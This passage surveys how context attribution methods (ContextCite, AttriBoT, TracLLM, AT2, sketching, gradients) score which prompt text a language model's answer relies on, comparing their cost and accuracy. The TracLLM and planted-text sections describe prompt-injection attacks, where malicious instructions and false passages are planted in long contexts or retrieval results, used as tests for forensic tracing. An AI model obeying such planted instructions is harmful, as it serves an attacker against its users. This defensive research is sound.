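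The objective also has a flaw that could make the scores unstable. Lowering all biases by the same amount reduces the penalty but leaves the attention weights, and therefore the answer, unchanged. This can continue forever, so no set of biases is best, and the result depends on where the optimiser starts and when it stops. Zhang and colleagues start from random biases and stop after 50 to 200 steps, or earlier if the answer's probability settles. They acknowledge that results vary between runs and prompts but don't report by how much.

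Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the optimisation must run again for every prompt and target token. At the speed that Liu and colleagues measured for one short example, 200 steps would take about 19 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for a plain gradient. The same computation could run more than 200 ablations, which for many prompts is enough to remove each sentence in turn. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the biases directly, which could make the scores faster to compute and more consistent.

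## How ablation methods attribute long prompts

Each ablation requires a separate run of the model, and a long prompt has far too many possible removals to test them all. The methods below reduce the number of runs or the computation per run, and most of these reductions rely on an assumption about how the model uses its context.

### Sentences and passages as sources

One reason to score sentences or passages instead of tokens is to reduce the number of model calls. Removing each token of a 10,000-token prompt in turn would take 10,000 calls, while removing each 100-word passage would take about 75. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences. The contexts in its five datasets averaged between 32 and 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides long documents into passages of 100 words.

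The other reason is that single words are poor units of evidence. Deleting one word often leaves a broken sentence that still reveals the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried words as sources, and they suggest that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, which makes separate scores less accurate. Sentences are not fully independent either. If one sentence is about John, the next is about Charlie and a third begins with "He", removing the sentence about Charlie changes the meaning of the third by making "He" refer to John.

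ContextCite deletes a source's text, while other methods hide it from attention. Hiding it leaves a gap between the positions of the remaining tokens, which may cause part of a measured drop.

For each altered prompt, the model computes the probability of its original response instead of writing a new one. To attribute one statement in a longer response, it computes that statement's probability given the altered prompt and the response so far. This can hide a source. For example, if a response gives a person's year of birth and then their age, removing the prompt passage that contains the year may hardly affect the age's probability, because the age still follows from the year in the response.

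### The cost of exact leave-one-out

Exact leave-one-out needs an extra call for every source because each score depends on the output for a different prompt. In long prompts, each call is expensive too. A forward pass takes roughly $2P$ operations per token in a model with $P$ parameters. With $n$ sources of $T$ tokens each, the $n$ ablations therefore take about

$$2PT\,n(n-1)$$

operations. With 100 sources, the model processes 99 sources in each of 100 calls, or 9,900 in total. Doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples the cost.

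Wang and colleagues timed exact leave-one-out with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a server with four A100 graphics cards. It took 192 seconds per response on a dataset whose documents average about 11,200 words, and 464 seconds on one whose documents average about 18,400. Documents with 1.6 times as many words thus took 2.4 times as long.

### AttriBoT

Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT system combines several ways of reducing the computation that leave-one-out requires. One of them, caching, involves no approximation. Because of the causal mask, removing a source leaves the keys and values of all earlier tokens unchanged, so the program can store them during the first call and reuse them. It must still recompute everything after the removed source, which is almost the whole prompt for the first source and little for the last, so caching saves about half the computation on average.

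Hierarchical search scores large units before small ones. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. AttriBoT removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two whose removal lowers the response's log-probability most, and joins them into a short context. It then removes the 20 sentences in that context one at a time. This takes 30 ablations instead of 100, and the last 20 use a context a fifth as long. The model processes 10 × 90 + 20 × 19 = 1,280 sentences instead of 100 × 99 = 9,900, so the search takes about 13% of the compute.

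The search relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents, the correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97. But a paragraph can contain one sentence that supports the response and another that contradicts it. Their effects may cancel, and the search would then discard both.

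A smaller model from the same family can also serve as a proxy, computing the probability of the large model's response after each ablation. This assumes that both models rely on the same sources. If the large model learned a fact in training that the proxy has to get from the prompt, the proxy's scores will overstate the importance of the passage that contains it.

To limit such errors, AttriBoT can use the proxy only to discard unpromising sources and then rescore the rest with the large model. On HotpotQA, discarding half of the sources this way kept 90 per cent of the important ones. The table shows the compute given by the paper's formulas for a context of 100 sentences and a 70-billion-parameter model.

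| Technique | Theoretical speed-up |
|---|---|
| Caching | 2.0 |
| Hierarchical search, keeping 2 of 10 paragraphs | 7.7 |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy | 8.8 |
| Same proxy, large model rescores the top half | 2.8 |
| Same proxy, large model rescores the top tenth | 8.1 |

The techniques reduce different parts of the computation, so their speedups can multiply. Combined, they sometimes made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. At that speed, attribution was 30 times faster than generating the response. Attribution can be faster than generation because a model generates a response one token at a time but can score a finished response in a single pass.

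### ContextCite

ContextCite removes many sources at once. It splits the context into $d$ sentences and draws random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability one half. Let $v_j$ be 1 if a subset includes sentence $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. For each subset, the model computes the probability $p(v)$ of the original response, and ContextCite converts this probability to the logit scale:

$$g(v) = \log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)}.$$

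A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so adding up the effects of several sentences could give an impossible value. Logits have no such limits. ContextCite then fits a linear surrogate model to the results,

$$\hat g(v) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j,$$

and uses the weight $w_j$ as the score of sentence $j$.

In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences with only 32 calls. Ordinary linear regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. If the response depends on only $k$ of the $d$ sentences, the number of calls needed is of order $k \log d$. Increasing the number of sentences from 100 to 10,000 only doubles $\log d$. The bound omits a constant, so it does not guarantee that 32 calls are enough.

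Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that attribution takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The actual figure is probably lower, because the altered contexts are half as long on average and scoring a response is faster than generating it. The 32 calls can also run in parallel, and their results can be reused for every statement in the response.

The first assumption is sparsity, meaning that each statement depends on only a few sentences in the prompt. To check it, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. In news summaries and answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, the number of relevant sentences was often small. If a response instead draws a little on each of 50 sentences, 32 calls are too few to separate their effects, and LASSO may give many of them a score of zero.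 Using up to 256 calls can improve the scores.

The second assumption is additivity, which means that the effect of removing two sentences equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In the 98-sentence example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and their effects roughly added up. Users can test the assumption on their own prompts by leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking whether the surrogate ranks them correctly.

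### Two passages with the same answer

Additivity fails when a context repeats information. Suppose two passages each state the answer. The response has a probability of 0.95 with both passages, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither. The corresponding logits are 2.944, 2.197 and −2.944.

Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 2.944 − 2.197, or about 0.75, which is the drop in the logit when that passage is removed and the other remains. The score is low because the model can still find the answer in the other passage, so it doesn't mean that the model ignored either one. The two scores add up to only 1.49, although removing both passages lowers the logit by 5.89.

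A linear fit to all four subsets gives each passage a weight of 2.94. Adding a passage raises the logit by 0.75 when the other passage is present and by 5.14 when it is absent. The weight is the average of these two effects, so removing a single passage never changes the logit by 2.94. The two weights add up to 5.89, so the fit divides the whole effect equally between the passages. The fitted model predicts probabilities of 0.98 with both passages, 0.75 with one and 0.14 with neither, and each prediction is off by 1.10 on the logit scale.

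Someone deciding whether it is safe to delete one passage needs the 0.75, while the 2.94 is more useful for finding where the answer could have come from.

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so it has the same difficulty with repeated information. If the two passages are in different paragraphs, each paragraph's score is low, and the search may discard both. If it discards just one, the other becomes the only source of the answer, and removing it from the shortened context has a large effect. The passage's score then depends on what the search discarded earlier.

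More copies also cause problems for ContextCite. Suppose five passages contain the answer and any one of them is enough. A random subset leaves out all five with a probability of 1/32, so there is a 36 per cent chance that all 32 subsets contain the answer. In that case, the ablations provide no evidence that these passages matter. Even a fit to every possible subset would give each passage only a sixteenth of the full effect, because a passage makes a difference only when the other four are absent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a likely cause of failure.

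### TracLLM

Wang and colleagues developed TracLLM partly to find malicious text in a long context after an attack. An attacker may plant several passages that each produce the same wrong answer, so the method has to handle repetition.

TracLLM searches for the $K$ passages that contribute most to the response. It repeatedly splits the context in half until there are more than $K$ groups. It then scores the groups, keeps the best $K$ and splits each of them in half. The search repeats these steps until every group is a single passage. With 100 passages and $K = 5$, the first round scores eight groups of 12 or 13 passages. Four more rounds score at most ten groups each, for a maximum of 48 group scores, and the context gets shorter each round.

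By default, TracLLM runs this search with three scores. One is the probability of the response when a group is the only context. Another is the leave-one-out drop in probability, which TracLLM doubles. The third is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. To estimate it, TracLLM adds the groups to an empty context in random order, records how much each group raises the response's probability, and averages each group's increase over many orders.

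Shapley values handle repetition better than ContextCite's fit does. If any one of five passages is enough to produce the full effect, each comes first among them in a fifth of the orders, so each is credited with a fifth of the effect instead of a sixteenth. TracLLM raises these scores further by averaging only the largest 20 per cent of each passage's increases. A passage's final score is the highest of its scores from the three searches. The scores for the two passages that state the same answer are as follows.

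| Score on the probability scale | Each passage |
|---|---|
| Passage as the only context | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out, before doubling | 0.05 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | 0.45 |
| Average of the largest 20 per cent of increases | 0.85 |
| TracLLM's final score | 0.90 |

Both passages now score highly, but the final scores no longer measure the effect of a removal or add up to a fixed total. Averaging only the largest increases can also favour noise. If an irrelevant passage happens to raise the probability in four of 20 random orders, its score is the average of those four increases.

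In the opposite case, a response needs two passages together. In one test, a planted passage contained Bob's favourite phrase and another contained an instruction to output it. A method that used each passage alone as the context found 14 per cent of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95 per cent. The Shapley value helps here because whichever passage is added second completes the instruction and raises the probability of the response.

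The search makes Shapley values practical to compute in long contexts. For documents averaging about 18,400 words, ordinary Shapley values with 20 orders took 4,280 seconds per response and were no more accurate than TracLLM, which took 645. For the shorter documents, the times were 1,876 and 404 seconds. Exact leave-one-out was faster than either, but repetition made it inaccurate. When Wang and colleagues planted the same instruction five times in the shorter documents, only 17 per cent of leave-one-out's five top-scoring passages contained planted text, compared with 72 per cent for ContextCite with 500 calls and 94 per cent for TracLLM.

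TracLLM assumes that a group containing an important passage will also have a high score. Wang and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values succeeds in two idealised cases: when the response requires all the responsible passages, and when any one of them is enough. Neither case allows a passage to count against the response. In a real context, a supporting passage and a contradicting one can cancel out within a group, as they can in AttriBoT's search, and TracLLM can't recover a group after discarding it.

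The proof also requires $K$ to be at least the number of responsible passages. If more than $K$ passages are responsible, a user can delete the ones TracLLM found and rerun TracLLM until the response changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 runs on average and found 80 per cent of the planted passages.

### AT2

ContextCite and TracLLM have to run new ablations for every prompt. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, runs its ablations once, in advance, and uses them to learn which attention heads are informative. For source $s$, let $A_{lh}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to all the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. The source's score is

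$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s),$$

where $\theta_{lh}$ is a learned weight for that head. Heads differ a lot in how informative they are. In one example, a model answered a question about the length of a player's field goals in an American football game. One head attended strongly to the three correct distances in the match report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

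To learn the head weights, AT2 uses 2,000 example prompts with 32 random ablations each. For every ablation, it adds up the scores of the remaining tokens and compares this sum with the logit of the response's probability. It then adjusts the weights to maximize the correlation between the two. This training takes about 64,000 forward passes for each language model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if AT2 has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite at 32 calls per prompt needs no such training, but AT2 uses less total compute after about 2,000 prompts. SelfCite also uses ablations during training, to reward models for citing the right parts of their context.

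Multiplying all of AT2's scores by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so the scores have no fixed unit. They can rank the sources in a prompt, but unlike 0.75 or 2.94, they don't estimate the size of an effect.

AT2's main assumption is that its head weights transfer to new prompts. Weights learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as weights learned from the task itself, and weights learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. The general training prompts had at most 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens, so using the weights on much longer prompts is an extrapolation. In the stress test, though, AT2 still separated relevant text from filler at 10,000 tokens. If the heads behave differently on a new kind of prompt, the scores will be wrong and nothing will flag the error, because AT2 runs no ablations on that prompt. Running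 a few test ablations could reveal the problem.

AT2 also ignores interactions between sources. It uses attention from the complete prompt, which doesn't show whether the model would use a second passage if the first were missing. Two passages could receive the same attention whether the response needs both or either one would be enough. Attention also reflects every token that is likely to come next, not just the one the model generates. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it may attend to evidence for both.

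### The sketching method

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) shows theoretically that, under certain conditions, the number of calls needed to approximate every leave-one-out value doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

Their method removes sources gradually. Each source $i$ has a number $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and every attention head multiplies the source's terms in the softmax by $1 - w_i$. The source is fully present at $w_i = 0$ and hidden at $w_i = 1$. Let $\phi(w)$ be the log-probability of the response, and let $e_i$ be the setting that hides source $i$ alone. A Taylor expansion then gives

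$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \dots,$$

with all derivatives taken at the full prompt. One backward pass provides the first-order terms for all sources. These are gradient scores, although the gradient is with respect to the attention mask instead of the embeddings. The higher-order terms correct for the curvature that makes a first-order estimate inaccurate.

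Computing the second derivatives one source at a time would be as slow as leave-one-out, so the method estimates them all together. It draws a random complex number $g_i$ for each source, with mean zero and an average squared size of one. It then computes how the gradient changes when the $w_i$ move in the direction $g$. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, this change is $Hg$. Multiplying its $i$-th entry by $\bar g_i$, the complex conjugate of $g_i$, gives

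$$\bar g_i (Hg)_i = H_{ii}|g_i|^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} H_{ij}\, g_j \bar g_i.$$

Over many random draws, the sum on the right averages to zero and the first term averages to $H_{ii}$, the second derivative for source $i$. A similar calculation gives the higher-order terms. The method repeats this for several random directions, drops the most extreme results and averages the rest. It also estimates the noise in each source's result and ablates the noisiest sources individually.

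To keep every error within a bound proportional to $\varepsilon$, with a fixed probability of success such as 99 per cent, the method needs on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

calls. The number of sources does not appear in this expression. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm limited to the same kinds of calls can do better by more than a constant factor. An algorithm with full access to the model's internal computations might.

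The constant in the proof is large. With the proof's settings, $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and a 99 per cent chance of success require about 19,500 calls, so exact leave-one-out needs fewer calls for any prompt with fewer sources than that. A sketching call also takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass because it includes a backward pass and several orders of derivatives. The settings are probably cautious, but the theoretical advantage may appear only in very long prompts.

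The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let $T^{(r)}$ contain all the coefficients of order $r$ in the Taylor expansion, including those for combinations of different sources. The proof requires

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha}{4^r}$$

for every order $r \ge 1$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients and $\alpha$ is a constant. The error bound is $\varepsilon\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must not grow with the prompt if the number of calls is to stay fixed. Stability therefore limits both the higher-order effects and the combined influence of all sources. A response that depended equally strongly on each new source would violate it in a long enough prompt.

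If stability fails, the omitted higher-order terms may be large, or interactions between sources may make the estimates noisy. The two passages with the same answer illustrate the noise. If the logit changes linearly with each $w_i$, it equals

$$2.944 - 0.747\,w_1 - 0.747\,w_2 - 4.394\,w_1 w_2.$$

The last term has no effect when only one passage is missing, so it doesn't change either leave-one-out value. But it contributes to $H_{12}$, which adds noise to both estimates. Even a perfect estimate would give each passage only 0.75 on this scale, because the method approximates leave-one-out.

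The only experimental evidence for stability is one small test. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a prompt with 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. They ablated that passage exactly, then kept it in the prompt while sketching the other 11. The estimated coefficients shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires. However, this calculation left out the passage with the largest effect, and a test on 11 passages can't show whether the coefficients stay bounded as a prompt grows to thousands of sources. Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that removing each passage in turn may be faster for a prompt this small.

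## Gradients and ablation compared on long prompts

Gradient norms have done worse than the ablation methods described above in most published comparisons. Many of these comparisons evaluate methods by removing text and measuring the drop in the response's probability, which favors ablation methods because they compute something close to this. Tests with planted text avoid this problem, but gradient norms usually do poorly on them too.

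### Results on ordinary documents

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with a gradient norm on three tasks: questions about whole Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), and news summaries. They used up to 1,000 examples per task and attributed each sentence of the responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. ContextCite matched or beat the gradient norm on every task with both models, even with only 32 ablations.

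The comparison used two metrics. The top-$k$ drop measures how far the response's log-probability falls when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead removes random sets of sources and measures the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the response's actual probabilities.

AT2 also consistently beat the gradient norm on these metrics. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* covers four datasets with 400 examples each, including Wikipedia articles of up to 20,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 tokens. AT2 did better with both tokens and sentences as sources, and also when the task was to attribute a reasoning model's answers to its own earlier reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared their system, AttriBoT, with several baselines, looking for the best trade-off between speed and faithfulness.

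The gradient baseline in the ContextCite and AT2 papers may be weaker than it needs to be. It sums the gradient norms of all the tokens in a source, so long sources score highly just for being long. Suppose a filler token scores 1 and a relevant token scores 1.5, the same ratio as in the stress test. A relevant sentence of 15 tokens then scores 22.5, while an irrelevant one of 30 tokens scores 30. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens would give the relevant sentence the higher score in this example.

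The main results for ContextCite and AT2 average over sources at all positions, so they don't show whether gradients fail mainly on sources in the middle, as the positional profiles would suggest.

### Metrics based on removal

No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because its top-ranked source is the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most. ContextCite has a similar advantage on LDS, because its scores are fitted to random ablations and LDS is computed on other random ablations. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) argue that such metrics tend to favour methods that perturb the prompt the same way the metrics do.

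Some of their results fit this pattern. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had a top-1 drop of 92.2, compared with 45.2 for ContextCite. ContextCite scored slightly higher on LDS (0.87 against 0.85). But with Llama-3-8B, ContextCite led on both metrics, so the match between method and metric doesn't explain all the results.

LDS also penalises the gradient norm for having no sign. Removing a sentence that contradicts the response makes the response more likely, but the gradient norm still gives that sentence a positive score, which predicts the opposite. Input × gradient is signed, so it could in principle get the direction right.

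These metrics are reasonable if the user wants to know which text to delete, because an attribution should then predict the effects of removal. The circularity matters more when removal has side effects. ContextCite deletes text both to compute its scores and to test them, so if a deletion changes the output by shifting the remaining text, predicting that change improves the method's test results.

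### Metrics that keep different amounts of text

Soft-removal metrics are meant to make the altered prompts less unnatural. They treat each token's score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero, while Soft-NC zeroes the embedding with probability $s_i$. Both measure how far the next-token distribution moves, as a fraction of how far it moves when all embeddings are zero. A good attribution produces a small shift under Soft-NS and a large one under Soft-NC.

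In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan show that Soft-NS keeps more of the prompt for methods that give higher scores, because the expected number of tokens it keeps is the sum of the tokens' scores. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Value Zeroing is an ablation method that zeroes token representations inside the model.

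| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most words. Value Zeroing came last and kept the fewest.

The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

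$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The rankings are the same, but the first method keeps 22 per cent of the tokens on average and the second keeps 40 per cent. With a target of 0.4, the correction takes the square root of the first method's scores, which makes the two sets identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

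With this correction, the gradient norm and Value Zeroing scored almost the same on Soft-NS. Averaged over five datasets, the gradient norm scored 0.500 on one model and 0.467 on the other, compared with 0.495 and 0.463 for Value Zeroing and 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. On Soft-NC, the gradient norm scored higher than Value Zeroing on one model (0.878 against 0.766) and lower on the other (0.490 against 0.516), where it was also slightly below random scores.

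Gradients come closer to an ablation method here than in the other comparisons. However, the datasets include single sentences and film reviews, so the result may not hold for long prompts. Most methods also beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. The correction equalises how much text each method keeps, but a method could still benefit from keeping the last few tokens in every prompt.

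Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in the same paper, combines gradients with attention. For each layer, it scores token $i$ by

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\Big),$$

where $o$ is the attention output at the last position, $v_i$ is the token's value vector, and $c$ runs over their entries. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the similarity between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A sink with a value near zero therefore scores little even if it receives most of the attention. Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC on both models after the correction, but its Soft-NS was below that of the plain gradient norm.

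### Tests with planted text

Wang and colleagues planted text in long prompts so that they knew which passages each attribution method should identify. In the first test, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document and kept the cases where the model followed it. In the second, a search system retrieved 50 texts, including five planted false ones. The table shows, for Llama-3.1-8B, the share of each method's five top-scoring passages that contained planted text.

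| Dataset | Chance | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | ContextCite, 500 calls | Each passage alone | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, 11,200 words | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| NarrativeQA, 18,400 words | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| QMSum, 10,600 words | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Natural Questions, 50 texts | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
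| HotpotQA, 50 texts | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| MS MARCO, 50 texts | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The chance column is an estimate. In MuSiQue, for example, an instruction sometimes crossed a boundary between passages and so occupied more than one. The published precision and recall imply that about six of the 112 passages contained planted text, so a random choice would be right about 5 per cent of the time.

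The gradient norm was barely better than chance on five of the six datasets. The exception was HotpotQA, where the gradient norm also beat leave-one-out. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts.

Repetition is another plausible cause, as it is for leave-one-out, because changing one instruction slightly has little effect while the other four remain. A test with a single planted instruction would separate noise from repetition. Wang and colleagues ran such a test on TracLLM and on scoring each passage alone, but not on gradients. TracLLM found 93 per cent of the planted passages. The password stress test also uses a single planted sentence, and the gradient norm gave relevant tokens only a small advantage in it.

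Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used planted instructions to test ContextCite. ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95 per cent of the time, but they did not test gradients on this task.

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) used questions whose answers appear word for word in the context. Their gradient baseline selected the span containing the token with the highest gradient, and they checked whether that span contained the answer. A method that uses the attention of a single, carefully chosen head was more accurate. The test removes no text, so it does not particularly favor the attention method.

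However, locating the answer in the context doesn't show that the model used it. Basu and colleagues found that their attention head still attended to the answer in the context when the model had answered from memory, so a method can pass this test by finding text that the model ignored. To rule out memory in one of their datasets, they replaced the true answer in the passage with a similar one, for example changing "Seattle" to "New York". If the model then answers "New York", it must have used the passage.

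Wang and colleagues placed their instructions at random, and their main results, like those of ContextCite and AT2, don't separate early, middle and late positions. Reporting the same scores by position would show whether gradients find planted text more often near the start or end of a prompt.

### Side effects of removing text

Deleting a sentence moves everything after it. In a model with RoPE, the effect on the final token depends on its distances to earlier tokens. Deleting sentence 190 of 200 brings the first 189 sentences closer to the final token, while deleting sentence 10 brings only nine closer. In a model with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, deleting an early sentence is more disruptive because every later token gets a different position vector.

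Removing a single sentence shifts token positions only slightly, but ContextCite removes about half of the sentences at once. In a 5,000-token prompt, this could bring the first sentence about 2,500 tokens closer to the question. Its scores therefore partly reflect how the model uses a prompt half as long. If the model relies less on middle text in longer prompts, ContextCite could overstate the importance of that text in the full prompt.

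Deleting the first sentence of a prompt can also change which token acts as the attention sink, because a different token then comes first. Part of the measured drop would then come from the change of sink rather than from the lost content. This doesn't happen when a BOS token or a fixed instruction stays at the start.

Hiding a source from attention, as AT2 and the sketching method from Liaw and colleagues do, keeps the remaining tokens at their original positions but leaves a gap where the source was. The softmax also redistributes the source's attention among the remaining tokens, which is a large change if the source contained an attention sink.

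Huang and Chan's paper includes a variant called fixed routing, which keeps the attention weights from the original prompt. In the two-token head described earlier, removing the sink normally raises the output from 0.1 to 1. With fixed routing, removing the sink has no effect because its value is zero. Removing the content token lowers the output to zero with or without fixed routing. However, like CP-LRP, fixed routing gives no credit to text that helps by directing attention.

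Removing text from anywhere in a prompt can make the prompt unnatural, though the effect is probably worse when the next sentence depends on the missing one. Soft removal doesn't fully solve the problem, since a prompt with randomly zeroed embeddings is not natural text either.

| Side effect | Dependence on position | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion shifts the remaining text | Yes, in a way that depends on the positional encoding | None that isolates it in these comparisons |
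| Hiding text leaves a gap | Probably | Liu found a 46-point loss of accuracy at 32,000 tokens after hiding all the filler |
| A new token becomes the sink | Mainly when the first source is removed | Barbero and colleagues measured the loss after removing BOS, but not the effect on attribution |
| The altered text is unnatural | Not necessarily | None that isolates it in these comparisons |
| The model already knows the answer | Not necessarily | Trinh and colleagues measured changes in scores and rankings after training |

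Sun and colleagues found that ablation tended to favour the later of two passages, so these methods can have a positional bias in practice. Their finding doesn't show which side effect, if any, caused the bias.

### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a passage states a fact that the model has learned. The answer has a probability of 0.95 with the passage and 0.90 without it, so removing the passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.05. For a model that hasn't learned the fact, the probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.05, a log-probability drop of 2.94. The passage supports the answer equally well in both cases, but its ablation score is more than 50 times as large in the second.

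Trinh and colleagues tested this effect by training models on cybersecurity texts. They built 1,987 test contexts, each with three passages from the training texts and three from texts the model had not seen. They then compared the rankings from four attribution methods before and after training: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal vectors.

The rankings changed considerably, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from the three methods that use the response's probability tended to fall after training, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. None of the methods could identify which passages the model had trained on. The best result was 52 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

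Trinh and colleagues hold that a faithful method should give a supporting passage the same score before and after training. That is the right standard for finding evidence to show a reader. But for measuring what the model needed from the prompt, the score should be lower after training, because the trained model can answer without the passage. Removal metrics can't settle this disagreement, since a method that scores the passage near zero will correctly predict that removing it has little effect.

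The study did not include gradients, but they could have a similar problem. When the model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the log-probability is small for every token. Scaling the scores to sum to one hides this, so a map could look normal even if the model hardly used the prompt.

SelfCite's training rewards come from ablation scores, so a model may receive little reward for citing a passage that states a fact the model can produce without it. Trinh and colleagues give SelfCite as an example of a system that could go wrong by treating attribution scores as direct evidence.

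### The cost for 200 sentences

For a prompt of 200 sentences, a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, while exact leave-one-out takes 201 forward passes. ContextCite takes between 32 and 256 forward passes on prompts about half as long.

A backward pass on a long prompt can take several times as long as a forward pass. Wang and colleagues' gradient scores took as long to compute as three to five ablations, where the time for one ablation is their leave-one-out time divided by the number of passages. The AT2 timings are consistent with this, implying that a backward pass took up to about four times as long as a forward pass.

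| Method, 200 sentences | Model calls | Approximate cost in full-length forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, one statement | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3–5 |
| Gradient norm, ten statements | 1 forward, 10 backward | 21–41 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 32 forward | 16 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 256 forward | 128 |
| Exact leave-one-out | 201 forward | 200 |

These estimates assume that the compute for a forward pass is proportional to the prompt's length. They also leave out shortcuts such as caching, which halves the compute needed for leave-one-out.

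Gradients lose their compute advantage when a response contains many statements, because each statement needs its own backward pass, while ContextCite and leave-one-out can use the same ablations for all of them. With ten statements, ContextCite at 32 ablations probably takes less compute than the gradient norm. At 256 ablations, ContextCite makes more calls than exact leave-one-out but still takes less compute overall because its prompts are shorter.

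Scoring each passage alone can be faster than computing a gradient, even for one statement. In the MuSiQue test, it took 4.2 seconds, compared with 8.8 for the gradient norm, and was far more accurate. However, it fails when the answer depends on combining two passages.

### Shortlisting before ablation

Gradient scores can be used to select which sentences to ablate. For a prompt of 200 sentences, one could compute the gradient, keep the 20 highest-scoring sentences and ablate each one separately. This would take about as much compute as 23 to 25 full-length forward passes, roughly an eighth of what exact leave-one-out requires. The shortlisted sentences would get exact leave-one-out scores, but an important sentence with a low gradient score could be left off the shortlist and never ablated.

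Positional bias makes this risk greater in the middle of the prompt. Suppose the first 10 and last 15 sentences score 3 because of their position, while most middle sentences score 1. A relevant middle sentence that scores 1.5 then ranks 26th and misses the shortlist, although it stands out clearly from its neighbours.

Dividing each score by the average at its position would put this sentence first. This also removes real positional effects, but that matters much less here than in a final attribution map because the ablations that follow measure each sentence's effect directly. Another option is to take the top two sentences from each tenth of the prompt. No published work appears to have tested either option with gradients.

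In the pruning test by Zhang and colleagues, the gradient norm's ranking was nearly as good as AT2's when half of the tokens remained, but clearly worse when only a tenth did. This suggests that a gradient shortlist of 100 sentences might be fairly safe, but it would only halve the computation. The comparison is rough because the test ranked tokens instead of sentences and required the remaining text to be enough for an answer.

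In a test with 12 short passages, Liaw and colleagues ranked the passages by the size of a derivative and shortlisted only the top one. This was the seventh passage, which contained the answer. Ablation confirmed that removing it lowered the log-probability more than removing any other passage did.

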